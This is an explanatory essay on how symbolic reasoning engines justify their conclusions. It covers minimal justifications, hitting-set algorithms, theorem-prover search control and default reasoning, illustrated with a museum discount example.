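A minimal justification for a conclusion g is a set J of statements from the knowledge base that entails g (J ⊨ g) and has no proper subset that entails g. Ana's discount has two minimal justifications, one for each of her proofs: {F2, R1}, which uses the student rule, and {F1, F3, R2}, which uses the rule for young residents. Both are minimal, although one is larger, because neither would still entail the discount if any statement were removed. Neither set includes R3, the rule about free entry.

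Ontology researchers call the statements in an ontology axioms, and they call the search for these minimal sets axiom pinpointing. Horridge, Parsia and Sattler wrote in *Justification Oriented Proofs in OWL* (2010) that minimal justifications had become the dominant form of explanation in tools for OWL, the standard language for ontologies on the web. A minimal justification can leave a reader far fewer axioms to examine. The medical ontology SNOMED has roughly 400,000 axioms, but a minimal justification for one of its conclusions has fewer than ten on average.

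### From a conclusion to a contradiction

A constraint solver looks for values that satisfy a list of constraints, and sometimes there are none. Čyras and colleagues describe a program that tries to reroute traffic through a telecommunications network and finds no route within the permitted number of hops. A useful explanation of the failure would pick out a few constraints that conflict. A minimal unsatisfiable subset is a set of constraints that cannot all hold together, but removing any one of them would let the rest hold.

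A program can find a minimal justification by searching for such a subset. As in a proof by contradiction, it adds the negated conclusion as a fixed constraint and looks for a minimal set of premises that conflicts with it. "Ana does not get a discount" conflicts with F2 and R1 together, but not with either alone. It also conflicts with F1, F3 and R2 together. The negated conclusion has to stay fixed because it is an assumption made for the test, not a statement the museum could delete.

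Arif and Marques-Silva (2015), in *Towards Efficient Axiom Pinpointing of EL+ Ontologies*, proved this correspondence for EL+, a description logic common in medicine. Their method gives each axiom a switch that a solver can turn on or off, so they could use fast, general-purpose solvers instead of writing a special algorithm for ontologies.

Solvers often return only an unsatisfiable core, which *An ASP-Based Framework for MUSes* (2025) defines as any set of clauses that cannot all hold. A core may therefore contain clauses that aren't needed for the contradiction. In Heule's formula with seven clauses, for example, a trimmed proof that derives z from C1, C2 and C3 uses every clause from C1 to C6, so those six form a core. But C2 to C6 already contradict each other. C4 and C5 make y false, C3 then makes x false, C2 makes z true, and C6 makes y true. These five clauses are a minimal unsatisfiable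 subset, because removing any one of them removes the contradiction.

### Deleting premises one at a time

*Efficient MUS Extraction* describes the basic way to shrink a core:

1. Get a core from a solver, which may discard many irrelevant constraints at once.
2. Remove one member and test whether the rest still contradict each other.
3. If they do, leave that member out. If they don't, put it back and mark it as necessary.
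4. Repeat until every remaining member is marked.

The same procedure finds a minimal justification if the test is whether the remaining premises still entail the conclusion. Here it starts with all six museum statements and goes through them in order.

| Statement removed | Statements left | Does Ana still get a discount? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | F2, F3, R1, R2, R3 | Yes | Leave F1 out |
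| F2 | F3, R1, R2, R3 | No | Put F2 back |
| F3 | F2, R1, R2, R3 | Yes | Leave F3 out |
| R1 | F2, R2, R3 | No | Put R1 back |
| R2 | F2, R1, R3 | Yes | Leave R2 out |
| R3 | F2, R1 | Yes | Leave R3 out |

After six tests, {F2, R1} remains. One pass is enough because, in ordinary logic, removing premises never creates a new conclusion. If the discount needs F2 when four other statements are present, it still needs F2 when some of those four are removed. Negation as failure breaks this rule, since removing the record of a suspension can restore free entry. The procedure is therefore reliable for Ana's discount but not for her free entry.

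If the program removes F2 first, the discount still follows from Ana's residence and age, and the program ends with {F1, F3, R2}. The order of deletions determines which explanation the reader sees, and it is unrelated to the order in which the engine tried its rules. The program could therefore cite Ana's residence and age when the engine had used the student rule.

Testing every axiom in SNOMED this way would take 400,000 tests. Horridge, Parsia and Sattler describe a shortcut in *Computing Explanations for Entailments in Description Logic Based Ontologies*. The program starts with axioms that share terms with the conclusion, adds more until the conclusion follows, and then prunes the set. This is a black-box method, which needs only yes-or-no answers from the reasoner about whether a set of axioms entails the conclusion.

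A glass-box method changes the reasoner itself. Programmers modified Pellet, an OWL reasoner, to track the axioms it used. Finding all the minimal justifications by tracking alone would have required undoing many of the optimisations that make Pellet fast, so its developers combined tracking with black-box tests. Horridge and colleagues compared the two approaches on conclusions from more than twenty ontologies, the largest with tens of thousands of axioms. The black-box method did as well or better, partly because tracking slowed the reasoner slightly.

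They recommend black-box methods, which also avoid difficult changes to a reasoner and do not tie a tool to one program. These are good engineering reasons, but the explanation is then no longer connected to the original run. A black-box tool could explain a conclusion that Pellet reached, but use a different reasoner to test the sets of axioms.

### Finding every minimal justification

The standard algorithm for finding all of them comes from work on faulty equipment. Reiter (1987), in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, wanted to identify which components of a device, such as an electronic circuit, could be broken. Ontology researchers apply the method to axioms instead of components. It builds a hitting-set tree:

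1. Find one minimal justification and place it at the root.
2. Draw a branch for each of its members, and delete that member from the knowledge base on that branch.
3. At the end of each branch, look for a minimal justification among the statements that are left. Reuse one already found if it contains none of the deleted statements. Then branch again.
4. If the conclusion no longer follows, stop. The deletions along the branch are a repair, a set of statements whose removal gets rid of the conclusion.
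5. Skip a branch if its deletions include a repair already found, or are the same as another branch's.

For Ana's discount, the tree looks like this:

```
{F2, R1}
    delete F2: {F1, F3, R2}
        delete F1: no discount     repair {F2, F1}
        delete F3: no discount     repair {F2, F3}
        delete R2: no discount     repair {F2, R2}
    delete R1: {F1, F3, R2}
        delete F1: no discount     repair {R1, F1}
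        delete F3: no discount     repair {R1, F3}
        delete R2: no discount     repair {R1, R2}
```

Each repair removes one statement from each minimal justification, so there are 2 × 3 = 6 possible repairs, all of them minimal. A museum that thought Ana should not have a discount would therefore have to remove at least two statements.

The tree gets its name because a repair "hits" every minimal justification by sharing a member with it. Conversely, any set that shares a member with all six repairs, and would no longer do so if any member were removed, is one of the two minimal justifications. Arif and Marques-Silva's program uses this relationship to work out the minimal justifications after first listing the minimal repairs.

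*A Correction to the Algorithm in Reiter's Theory of Diagnosis*, by Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson, fixes a bug in Reiter's algorithm that arises only when some of the sets supplied to it are not minimal. Suppose the root is {a, b} and the algorithm later receives the smaller set {b}. It then removes the branch for a as redundant. But it may already have skipped another branch because that branch led to the same repair, {a, b}, as the branch for a. That repair is then missing from the tree. A tool avoids the problem if it shrinks every set to a minimal one before using it.

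### A billion minimal justifications from 121 statements

The number of minimal justifications can grow as fast as the number of routes through one of Cyc's chains. If a chain has n stages with two routes through each, its conclusion has 2ⁿ minimal justifications. For example, if each route uses two rules, a chain of 30 stages needs 120 rules and one starting fact, and its conclusion has more than a billion minimal justifications.

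There are far fewer minimal repairs than minimal justifications. A minimal repair deletes either the starting fact or one rule from each of the two routes at a single stage. There are four ways to do the latter at each of the 30 stages, which makes 4 × 30 + 1 = 121 repairs. In a case like this, someone who wants to remove the conclusion should list the repairs rather than the minimal justifications.

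Alrabbaa and colleagues note that finding one minimal justification in the description logic EL takes only polynomial time. Deciding whether there is one with at most *n* members is NP-complete, so a tool can produce a minimal set quickly without establishing whether a smaller one exists. Finding all the minimal sets is much harder than finding one, and *Simple minimally unsatisfiable subsets of 2-CNFs* (2026) reports that the difficulty depends on the kind of formula. For Horn formulas, which include rules like those about Ana's discount, there is a method that finds each new set in polynomial time, however many sets there are. For formulas whose clauses each offer two alternatives, like Heule's, the complexity of listing them all is still "wide open".

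Conclusions in real ontologies seem to have far fewer minimal justifications than the worst case allows. Arif and Marques-Silva tested 450 conclusions from four medical ontologies, including SNOMED, and their program listed every minimal justification for 448 of them within an hour each. Those conclusions could still have many justifications, since a program can list many in an hour, but numbers like a billion are very unlikely.

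An earlier program finished only 241 of the 450 cases, although both programs found the same number of minimal justifications in 429. In most of the unfinished cases, the earlier program had found every minimal justification but could not establish that there were no more. Completeness matters to anyone using the list to decide what a conclusion depends on, because one missing justification can make a dispensable premise look essential.

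The sets are usually small. In nine ontologies that Horridge and colleagues tested, the average size ranged from two to eight axioms. The largest set had 36 axioms and came from an ontology of the periodic table that contained 100.

### Unused parts of an axiom

A minimal justification has no spare premises, but a premise can have spare parts. Arif and Marques-Silva use a small ontology, adapted from the medical ontology GALEN, which entails that endocarditis is a heart disease. In plain English, its seven statements are:

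| Label | Statement |
|---|---|
| E1 | Endocarditis is an inflammation that occurs in the endocardium |
| E2 | An inflammation is a disease that acts on tissue |
| E3 | The endocardium is a tissue inside a heart valve |
| E4 | A heart valve is inside the heart |
| E5 | A heart disease is a disease that occurs in the heart, and vice versa |
| E6 | If x is inside y and y is inside z, then x is inside z |
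| E7 | If x occurs in y and y is inside z, then x occurs in z |

E1 and E2 make endocarditis a disease. E1 also places it in the endocardium, E3 and E7 place it in a heart valve, and E4 and E7 place it in the heart. It is therefore a heart disease by E5. The only minimal justification contains every statement except E6.

The conclusion doesn't depend on inflammations acting on tissue or on the endocardium being a tissue. It also needs only half of E5, that a disease in the heart is a heart disease. A laconic justification omits such material, so its axioms have no superfluous parts and the remaining parts are as weak as possible. A precise justification also puts those parts into separate axioms. Horridge and colleagues intend laconic justifications for readers, and precise ones for editors who want to delete one claim from an axiom and keep the rest. A laptop could typically find all the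 laconic justifications for a conclusion in tens of seconds.

Laconic justifications can also remove some of the irrelevant details that Salmon objected to. If the rule is simply that men do not get pregnant, and a single axiom describes John Jones as a man who takes birth control pills, the minimal justification includes the whole axiom, while the laconic one keeps only the fact that Jones is a man.

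### Can people follow a minimal justification?

Horridge and colleagues took more than 100 conclusions from published ontologies, generated justifications for them and studied whether people could work out how the axioms led to each conclusion. A wide range of people could not understand about 20% of the justifications. The study was exploratory, so the figure is a rough guide, but the examples were not designed to be difficult.

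One that gave many people trouble has only five axioms:

- No person is a movie.
- Everything R-rated is a cat movie.
- Every cat movie is a movie.
- Something is R-rated if and only if it has a thriller script or all its violence levels are high.
- Anything that has a violence level is a movie.

The five axioms entail that no person can exist, though some participants doubted that they justified this conclusion. The condition "all its violence levels are high" is true of anything with no violence level, such as a chair. Anything without a violence level is therefore R-rated, which makes it a cat movie and so a movie. Anything with a violence level is a movie by the last axiom. Everything is therefore a movie, and since no person is a movie, no person can exist.

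A minimal justification doesn't include the step "everything is a movie", and a reader who misses that step will probably not understand the rest. Horridge and colleagues proposed adding such steps to make a "justification-oriented proof". Their program replaces some of the axioms with a lemma, an intermediate conclusion that follows from them, if the resulting set is easier to understand. It then gives the lemma its own minimal justification and repeats the process where needed.

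The program judges what is easier by adding up a complexity score. For example, a set gets 10 points for each type of axiom it contains, and 50 if it has a hidden consequence like "everything is a movie". The program also has to reject useless lemmas. The five axioms imply that nothing can be a person, so they also entail that every person is a chair, which is true in the ontology but explains nothing. The program therefore avoids drawing ordinary lemmas from sets of axioms which imply that some category can have no members or must include everything.

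The weights came partly from the study and partly from intuition. Horridge and colleagues left detailed user tests of the finished proofs for later. The proofs also took longer to compute than minimal justifications. In the slowest of the nine ontologies, a minimal justification took about one second on average and a proof about four minutes.

The program chooses lemmas by score and uses the reasoner only as a black box. The lemma "Everything is a movie" may be exactly what a reader needs, but the reasoner may not have derived it to reach its answer.

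### Readable steps from a solver's log

In *Using Certifying Constraint Solvers for Generating Step-wise Explanations*, Bleukx, Flippo and colleagues (2025) point out that a minimal unsatisfiable subset of constraints can also be too large to understand. They instead produce a sequence of small steps, each deriving something simple, such as the value of one Sudoku cell, until they reach a contradiction.

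Their method starts from the solver's proof log. It removes variables the user never defined, restates the reasons in terms of the user's constraints, and discards steps that are unnecessary or too complicated to show. It can then shrink the reasons for each remaining step by local minimisation, which selects only from the reasons already listed for that step, or by global minimisation, which can choose from all the user's constraints and everything derived earlier.

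Bleukx and colleagues tested these options on 100 Sudokus with no solution and compared them with an earlier method that builds the steps without a log.

| Method | Average number of steps | Average number of constraints in the hardest step |
|---|---|---|
| Log, without minimisation | 85.9 | 7.5 |
| Log, with local minimisation | 82.0 | 4.2 |
| Log, with global minimisation | 62.6 | 3.4 |
| Earlier method | 37.2 | 1.2 |

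The method without minimisation was about 100 times faster than the earlier one, and even the slowest version that used the log was at least 10 times faster. But the explanations that stayed closest to the log were the longest and had the hardest steps. Local minimisation can drop a constraint that the solver used but did not need, and global minimisation can add constraints that the solver did not use for that step. In one Sudoku example, the reasons listed for placing a 4 in a cell are already minimal, but global minimisation replaces them with different Sudoku rules that give the same 4.

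Smaller explanations are not always easier to read, either. In *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles*, Foschini, Defresne and colleagues (2025) compare two explanations for the same Sudoku cell and consider the larger one easier to follow. It uses eight filled cells and one rule, while the smaller one uses four filled cells and three rules.

They then tested a program that learns what each person prefers. Thirty participants compared pairs of Sudoku explanations, and the program used their choices to predict what they would like on a new puzzle. After 30 comparisons, participants chose the program's explanation over the smallest one 70.7% of the time, chose the smallest 10.8% of the time, and had no preference in the remaining cases. After just 10 comparisons, they had chosen the smallest explanation more often, so size is a reasonable guide when nothing is known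 about the reader. The experiment measured which explanation people liked, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

Rachmut, Vasileiou and colleagues (2025) found in *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* that users preferred shorter explanations. The explanations in their study compared the costs of two options, such as two meeting times, so the result may not apply to sets of premises.

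### What suffices and what the engine used

A minimal justification is a set of premises from the knowledge base that entails the conclusion and has no proper subset that does. Anyone with a sound and complete reasoner can check both properties. The set provides much less information about how the engine reached its conclusion.

Shrinking can remove a premise that the engine used. In the endocarditis example, a reasoner might use E6 to derive that the endocardium is inside the heart, and then apply E7 once to place endocarditis there. Arif and Marques-Silva's encoding includes both this derivation and the one that applies E7 twice. A reasoner that used E6 this way would have used all seven statements, but the only minimal justification leaves E6 out. If E6 contained a mistake that led to false conclusions elsewhere, a programmer reading this explanation would have no reason to check E6.

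A minimal set of premises does not identify the inference steps the engine took, even when it contains exactly the premises the engine used. Reiter shows two refutations that reach a contradiction in different ways from the same assumptions about which components work. He calls them "inessential variants", and his algorithm avoids computing both. This is appropriate for finding a broken component, because only the assumptions matter for that task.

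Removing a premise removes the conclusion only if the premise appears in every minimal justification, so showing just one justification can also lead readers to think that every premise in it is indispensable. All six statements are indispensable in the endocarditis example, which has only one minimal justification. Ana's two minimal justifications share no premises, so neither F2 nor R1 is indispensable. A tool that had found every minimal justification could mark the indispensable premises, so that readers could identify them without reading the whole list.

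The museum's auditor would learn from the full list that residence can support a discount for a young resident who is also a student. But the list is the same whether R1 or R2 comes first in the file, so the auditor still needs a record of the run to find out whether the engine relied on residence.

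## How the search for a proof shapes the proof that is shown

A proof trace omits nearly all of the search, and premise 3 is that these omissions made no difference. This looks safe in ordinary deduction, because adding a fact never removes a conclusion. Nothing in the branches an engine abandoned could therefore have invalidated a proof it found elsewhere.

But search control can still affect:

- which of several proofs the reader sees;
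- which conclusions the engine reaches before its time or memory runs out;
- which of several correct answers comes first, when someone acts on the first answer.

Swapping the museum's two discount rules changed only the proof. Modern theorem provers make many more choices than the museum's engine, and some matter more.

### How Vampire searches

Most leading provers for first-order logic use a method called the given-clause loop. Kovács and Voronkov, in *First-Order Theorem Proving and VAMPIRE* (2013), explain how it works in the prover Vampire, which keeps clauses it has already used in an "active" set and clauses waiting their turn in a "passive" set:

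1. Vampire negates the statement to be proved, turns it and the axioms into clauses, and puts them in the passive set.
2. It picks one passive clause, the given clause. It usually alternates between the oldest clause and the lightest, meaning the one with the fewest symbols.
3. It moves that clause to the active set and draws every inference it can from that clause and the other active ones.
4. It simplifies the new clauses and discards redundant ones. For example, "Ana is a student or a resident" is redundant if Vampire already has "Ana is a student".
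5. It adds the remaining new clauses to the passive set and returns to step 2. It stops when it derives a contradiction, has no clauses left to pick, or runs out of time or memory.

In one example, Vampire proved that a group is commutative (x · y = y · x) if every element multiplied by itself gives the identity. It generated 203 formulas in 7 milliseconds, and 26 of them appear in the proof, including the five it started with. The waste can be much greater on harder problems. According to *Interactive Visualization of Saturation Attempts in Vampire* (2020), clauses irrelevant to the proof often slow the search by several orders of magnitude.

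*Better Proof Output for Vampire*, by Reger, explains that each line of a printed Vampire proof contains a number, a formula, the inference rule and the numbers of the premises. Vampire numbers formulas in the order it generates them, so the numbers are a partial record of the search. In the commutativity proof they jump from 87 to 188. A reader can work out that Vampire generated 100 other formulas in between, but not what they were or why it tried them. In a run that Reger prints, step 188 is numbered 126, so Vampire must have generated fewer formulas before reaching it.

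Vampire often fails when run with a single combination of options, so users normally have it try many. *The Vampire Diary* (Bártek, Bhayat and colleagues, 2025) calls each combination of the prover's more than 200 options a strategy. Vampire works through a schedule of strategies until one succeeds or time runs out. Its developers chose the schedules by experiment because the prover's behaviour is "so chaotic" that even experts often guess wrong about which options will help. The proof comes from the strategy that succeeded and contains nothing from those that failed before it.

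Vampire can discard redundant clauses without losing the ability to prove any conclusion, as long as it eventually performs every inference. Its limited resource strategy is riskier because it discards clauses that Vampire estimates it will not reach before the time limit, even if a proof might need them. This usually helps, because the search has fewer clauses to process. Kovács and Voronkov have seen Vampire find proofs with a time limit of less than 5% of the time it needed with no limit. The time limit therefore changes the course of the search as well as its length, though it does not appear in the proof.

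### Neural networks that pick the next clause

Age and weight are crude guides to which clause will be useful. *Efficient Neural Clause-Selection Reinforcement* (Suda, 2025) replaces them with a neural network that scores every passive clause, and Vampire always picks the highest-scoring one. To train the network, Suda ran the prover on thousands of problems and kept the successful searches. At each point in those searches where Vampire had picked a clause, the training adjusted the network to score the clauses that ended up in the proof above the other passive clauses. Suda then repeated the process with the improved network.

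With about ten seconds per problem, the best network helped Vampire solve 20% more problems that were not in the network's training data. On problems that Vampire could solve with or without a network, it needed on average 5.5 times fewer given clauses when guided by a network from the main experiment. In a longer experiment, Vampire solved 49 problems that no prover had solved before.

Chvalovský, Suda and Urban (2026), in *Teaching Vampire New Tricks*, trained separate networks on problems from the proof assistants Mizar, Isabelle and Coq, and tested each on 5,000 new problems from the same source.

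| Source of the problems | Solved without a network | Solved with a network |
|---|---|---|
| Mizar | 1,543 | 3,101 |
| Isabelle | 2,178 | 2,715 |
| Coq | 399 | 772 |

When a network trained on problems from one source was used on problems from another, Vampire usually did worse than it did without a network. A single network trained on all the sources together did almost as well on each source as the network trained only on that source.

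Chvalovský and colleagues also looked at two versions of a theorem. The short version supplies only the facts that the human proof used, and the long version supplies everything that came earlier in the Mizar library. They tried one network trained on Mizar problems and another trained on TPTP, a large library of test problems. Both networks led Vampire to a proof of the short version, but the proofs were different. Only the TPTP network led to a proof of the long version, possibly because the Mizar network had trained only on short versions. The choice of network therefore determined which proof of the short version a reader would see, and whether they would see any proof of the long version.

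The printed proofs show no sign of the network. Every step is an ordinary inference, so a reader can check the proof without trusting the network. This is a great advantage for anyone who wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it also means that a reader cannot tell from the proof what made it possible to find.

Provers also need premises selected before the search begins, and researchers have trained networks for this task too. In *A Qualitative Comparison of the Suitability of Four Theorem Provers* (Lange, Caminati and colleagues, 2013), proofs about auctions took a fraction of a second when the prover had exactly the right axioms, and up to hours when it did not. Chvalovský and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which learning-based provers solved about 75% of Mizar problems when given only the facts from the human proof, and about 60% when given everything earlier in the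 library. If premise selection drops a fact that every proof needs, the prover cannot find a proof, however long it searches.

### Learned search in Cyc

Cyc's justifications leave out its Tactician's choices and its time budgets. Sharma, Witbrock and Goolsbey (2016), in *Controlling Search in Very Large Commonsense Knowledge Bases*, measured how much difference better choices can make. Cyc has so many general rules that a question about the stages of a birthday party can lead it to a rule about atoms absorbing light. They added two ways of scoring the possible next steps:

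- Decision trees record what kinds of things each rule has worked for in the past. If a rule about locations has worked for universities and stadiums in American cities, Cyc puts off using it for a question about a leaf cell.
- A statistical model predicts how many answers a subquestion will have, from features such as how deep in the search it lies.

They tested Cyc on 3,748 queries, with five minutes for each.

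| Subject | Queries | Answered before | Answered after | Hours taken before | Hours taken after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 307 | 48% | 99% | 13.7 | 0.8 |
| Biology | 1,705 | 64% | 96% | 55.0 | 4.0 |
| Other, including common sense | 1,736 | 26% | 92% | 100.8 | 6.8 |

The scores changed only the order in which Cyc tried things, without adding any facts or rules, yet Cyc answered roughly 1,850 more queries. Cyc's justifications omit the scores. If we switch off the scores, about half of Cyc's answers disappear, so premise 3 is false for those answers.

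Cyc would recover some of them with more time, though it had initially failed on a few of the queries even with 20 minutes. More time also narrows the gap for Vampire. Chvalovský and colleagues spent 20 days looking for good strategies, with and without networks. The strategies without networks together solved 12,720 TPTP problems, and the networks added only 527 more. In a schedule limited to about ten seconds per problem, though, adding the networks raised the share of problems solved from 67.8% to 76.1%. Search control matters most when an engine has to answer quickly, as most systems do in practice.

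Sometimes giving a prover more time doesn't help. *Who Finds the Short Proof?* describes George Boolos's puzzle, which has a very simple proof in first-order logic, but one with an astronomical number of steps. When researchers added two definitions in a more expressive logic, the prover E found a short proof by itself. In that case the trace shows what made the difference, because the definitions, unlike a network's scores, are among its premises.

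In ordinary deduction, running out of time can only make the engine miss an answer. When a conclusion rests on failing to find an objection, the engine may also accept a conclusion that a longer search would have overturned.

### Clause order and the cut in Prolog

Prolog is a programming language in which a program consists of facts and rules, which Prolog programmers call clauses. It chains backward and tries clauses in the order they appear in the file, much as MYCIN tried its rules in numeric order. Suppose the museum gives each visitor one free tour and has these two rules, where ":-" means "if":

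```
free_tour(X, gallery) :- student(X).
free_tour(X, garden)  :- under_25(X).
```

Ana qualifies for both tours. If a booking program queries Prolog for a tour she can have, Prolog returns "gallery", and returns "garden" only if the program requests another answer. If someone swaps the two rules, Prolog returns "garden" first, so a program that takes the first answer will book Ana on a different tour. Both answers are correct, and each has a sound proof that doesn't mention the other answer.

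A programmer can also make Prolog stop looking for alternatives. The cut, written as an exclamation mark, commits Prolog to the clause it is using and to the choices it has made so far within that clause:

```
free_tour(X, gallery) :- student(X), !.
free_tour(X, garden)  :- under_25(X).
```

Prolog now proves that Ana is a student, reaches the cut and discards the garden rule. It returns only "gallery", even if more answers are requested. If the order of the rules is reversed, it returns "garden" and then "gallery", because it uses the garden rule before it reaches the cut.

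With the gallery rule first, the cut stops Prolog from ever offering Ana the garden tour. But if a clerk asks specifically whether she can have it, Prolog answers yes, because the gallery rule does not match that question and Prolog never reaches the cut. The cut also takes Prolog outside ordinary deduction. If the museum had no record that Ana was a student, Prolog would offer her the garden tour, and adding the record would remove that offer. A trace that prints the gallery rule may include the exclamation mark, but it will not show the rule that Prolog skipped.

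Many questions have more than one correct answer. Sharma and colleagues mention that Cyc has more than 6,700 answers to a query that asks for kinds of person. Lange and colleagues studied a type of auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the highest of the remaining bids. If two people tie for the highest bid, the definition lets either of them win, and the paper notes that a real auctioneer may choose at random. A logic program that tried bidders in the order they registered, and stopped at the first one who fit the definition, would always favour whoever registered earlier. Its proof would show that the winner made one of the highest bids, which is also true of the tied bidder who lost.

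### Discovery and justification

A defender of traces can answer that none of this belongs in an explanation. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach distinguished how someone arrives at an idea from the grounds for accepting it. The chemist August Kekulé said that he thought of benzene's ring structure while dozing, when he pictured a snake biting its own tail. Chemists accepted the structure because it fitted the evidence, and a textbook can explain why benzene is a ring without mentioning how Kekulé thought of it.

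On this view, the search is the engine's equivalent of Kekulé's dream. The premises and steps justify the conclusion equally well whether a network, a lucky time limit or the order of a file led the engine to them. If an explanation is supposed to give the justification, it can leave out the search.

This is a good answer when search control only determines which proof the reader sees. Vampire proved the same theorem with both networks. The proofs differed, but each is a complete justification and an accurate record of inferences that Vampire made. Why Vampire found one proof instead of the other is a question about discovery, and most readers have no reason to ask it.

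The answer is much weaker when the search determines whether the engine reaches a conclusion. Suppose the museum grants free entry only if its engine finds a proof within a second, and the network guiding the engine was trained on past student visitors. The engine finds proofs for students in time, but it often runs out of time on young residents who are just as entitled to free entry. A defender can point out that every conclusion the engine reaches is sound and that running out of time produces no false ones. The proofs do justify each admission, but they don't explain why the museum admits students and often turns away these residents.

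Justification also cannot explain a choice between correct answers. Ana's grounds for the gallery tour are no better than her grounds for the garden tour, so they cannot be why the museum sent her to the gallery. The losing bidder in the tied auction may accept that the winner qualified, but wants to know why the program chose the other person, and the reason was the order of registration.

An explanation could easily include the order of registration, which is a single fact that anyone can understand. A network's influence is harder to explain. Chvalovský and colleagues recorded a successful search and had a second network score the same clauses without affecting the run. The search selected one clause immediately based on the first network's scores, but the second network's scores would have put it about 8,000th in the queue. This comparison shows which steps depended on the network, but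 not why it scored them as it did. Each network has about 250,000 adjustable numbers, and after a "painstaking analysis" of individual problems, the researchers had not found a single dominant explanation for the differences between the networks.

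## Conclusions that rest on finding no evidence to the contrary

The museum's engine concluded that Ana gets in free partly because it searched for a suspension and found none. If that search ended too early, the answer could be wrong, so premise 3, that what the trace left out made no difference, is weakest here.

### Default rules and the closed-world assumption

Birds fly, but penguins, ostriches, dead birds and birds covered in oil do not. Raymond Reiter's default logic expresses such generalisations as rules of the form

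(γ : θ) / τ

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) explains that an engine may conclude τ if it knows γ and has no evidence that θ is false. Here are the rule about birds and R3, the museum's rule about free entry, in this form:

(bird(X) : flies(X)) / flies(X)

(discount(X) : not suspended(X)) / free_entry(X)

An engine whose only fact about Tweety is that Tweety is a bird will conclude that Tweety flies, and will withdraw the conclusion if someone adds the fact that Tweety is a penguin.

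Negation as failure, which the museum's engine uses, is one way to test θ. It relies on the complete knowledge assumption, which Poole and Mackworth also call the closed-world assumption. Under an open-world assumption, failing to find a fact doesn't show that it is false.

In the encyclopedia's example, a travel agent finds no direct flight from Oshkosh to Minsk in a database and tells the client that there isn't one. Rich (1983), in *Default Reasoning as Likelihood Reasoning*, accepts this conclusion as certain for an airline's database, but argues that in many other fields, relying on a missing record should lower confidence in the conclusion. Rich adds that a fact's absence from the records is stronger evidence against it if the fact would have been important. The museum is more likely to have recorded a ban for damaging a painting than a ban for running in the corridor.

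Ana's trace records the failed search in one line, "no proof of suspended(ana) found". A trace that lists only facts and rules would omit the search. For Tweety, such a trace would contain only the fact that Tweety is a bird and the rule that birds fly. It would not show that the engine looked for exceptions or how far it looked.

### A twelve-step proof and a ten-step limit

Suppose Ana's museum joins a group of twelve as museum 1, and each museum agrees to honour suspensions at the next one on the list. The shared knowledge base records that museum 12 suspended Ana last month. The engine can prove in twelve steps that she is suspended at museum 1, by applying the agreement eleven times and then matching the recorded fact.

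But the engine allows only ten steps for each search. It starts with the goal of proving that Ana is suspended at museum 1, replaces it with the same goal for museum 2, and continues down the list. After ten steps, it has reached the goal for museum 11 and stops. It has found no proof of a suspension, so it concludes that she gets in free.

The trace is identical to the one the engine printed before the museum joined the group. F2, R1 and R3 are all in the knowledge base, and it is true that the engine found no proof of a suspension. But the answer is wrong, and raising the limit to twelve steps would reverse it without changing any fact or rule in the trace. Premise 3 is therefore false. A clerk who checked the trace line by line would find nothing to correct, because the trace omits the setting that caused the mistake.

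*Negation as Failure* (Clark, 1978) allows an engine to infer that a statement is false if every possible proof of it fails. The museum's engine broke this condition because its search was interrupted before it had tried every proof. The engine could also wrongly admit Ana after a complete search, if museum 12 had never recorded her suspension. The trace would show the same line in both cases, but the museum would fix the first by changing the limit and the second by correcting its records.

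Engines cannot always search until every proof has failed. *Some Representational Issues in Default Reasoning* (Reiter and Criscuolo, 1980) points out that no general method can always confirm that a set of first-order statements is free of contradictions, even with unlimited time. Reiter and Criscuolo also worry that a rule such as "birds fly" has too many exceptions to check one by one.

Their solution is to store knowledge as a network and have the engine follow the links from Tweety. If the engine doesn't reach "does not fly" within some number of links, r, they consider it a "good bet" that Tweety flies. The engine doesn't have to examine its facts about penguins, because no links lead to them from Tweety. But if r is ten, the engine will miss an exception twelve links away, just as the museum's engine missed Ana's suspension.

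A defender of traces could accept the risk of relying on a failed search and state it in the trace. The trace would then include the line "no proof of suspended(ana) found within 10 steps", and the reader would know what the answer depends on. This is a good repair and adds only a few words, but the engine has to record how each search ended.

Cyc could make the same kind of mistake, since almost all of its knowledge is true only by default and its searches have limits. According to Cycorp's glossary, Cyc also checks a rule's ordinary conditions eagerly, but not its exceptions. It may therefore build much of an argument before it looks for exceptions, when less of its time budget remains.

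### The Nixon diamond

Richard Nixon was a Quaker and a Republican. Suppose Quakers are typically pacifists and Republicans typically are not. The first default rule supports the conclusion that Nixon was a pacifist, and the second supports the opposite. Logicians call this example the Nixon diamond, after the shape of its diagram.

Default logic handles such conflicts with extensions, which are sets of beliefs that someone could reasonably hold given the facts and the default rules. Let Γ be the facts, Δ the default rules, and Cn(S) everything that follows from a set S in ordinary logic. A set E is an extension if it is the union of E₀, E₁, E₂ and so on, where

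E₀ = Γ

Eᵢ₊₁ = Cn(Eᵢ) ∪ {τ | (γ : θ)/τ ∈ Δ, γ ∈ Eᵢ and ¬θ ∉ E}

The final condition refers to the finished set E, so we have to guess an extension and then check it. Suppose we guess that E contains "Nixon is a pacifist". The Quaker rule applies, but the Republican rule doesn't, because E contradicts its assumption that Nixon is not a pacifist. The rules therefore produce the set we guessed, so it is an extension. A set containing "Nixon is not a pacifist" also passes the check. A set containing neither statement fails, because nothing in it would stop the rules from applying.

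A credulous reasoner accepts anything that holds in at least one extension, while a sceptical reasoner accepts only what holds in all of them. According to Rich, when two conclusions conflict, a system built on extensions would produce one or the other unpredictably, because whichever it draws first blocks the other.

If the engine tries the Quaker rule first, its trace will correctly show that Nixon is a Quaker, that Quakers are typically pacifists, and perhaps that nothing established so far contradicts the conclusion that he is a pacifist. If it tries the Republican rule first, it will print an equally correct trace for the opposite conclusion. Swapping these two rules therefore reverses the answer, whereas swapping the museum's two discount rules changed only the proof of Ana's discount.

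Some early systems settled conflicts by choosing the shortest path through a network. Reiter and Criscuolo show the problem with this by replacing the Republican rule with two statements, that Republicans are typically hawks and that no hawk is a pacifist. The path to "not a pacifist" is now one link longer, so the system concludes that a Quaker Republican is a pacifist. A trace of the chosen path would not show that the system chose it because it was shorter.

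Rich proposes giving each rule a certainty factor, like those in MYCIN, and subtracting the certainty of the weaker conclusion from that of the stronger. With 0.99 for the Quaker rule and 0.8 for the Republican one, the system concludes with a certainty of 0.19 that the man is a pacifist. The order of the rules no longer matters, but the result depends on the exact numbers, and a trace has to include both rules to explain it.

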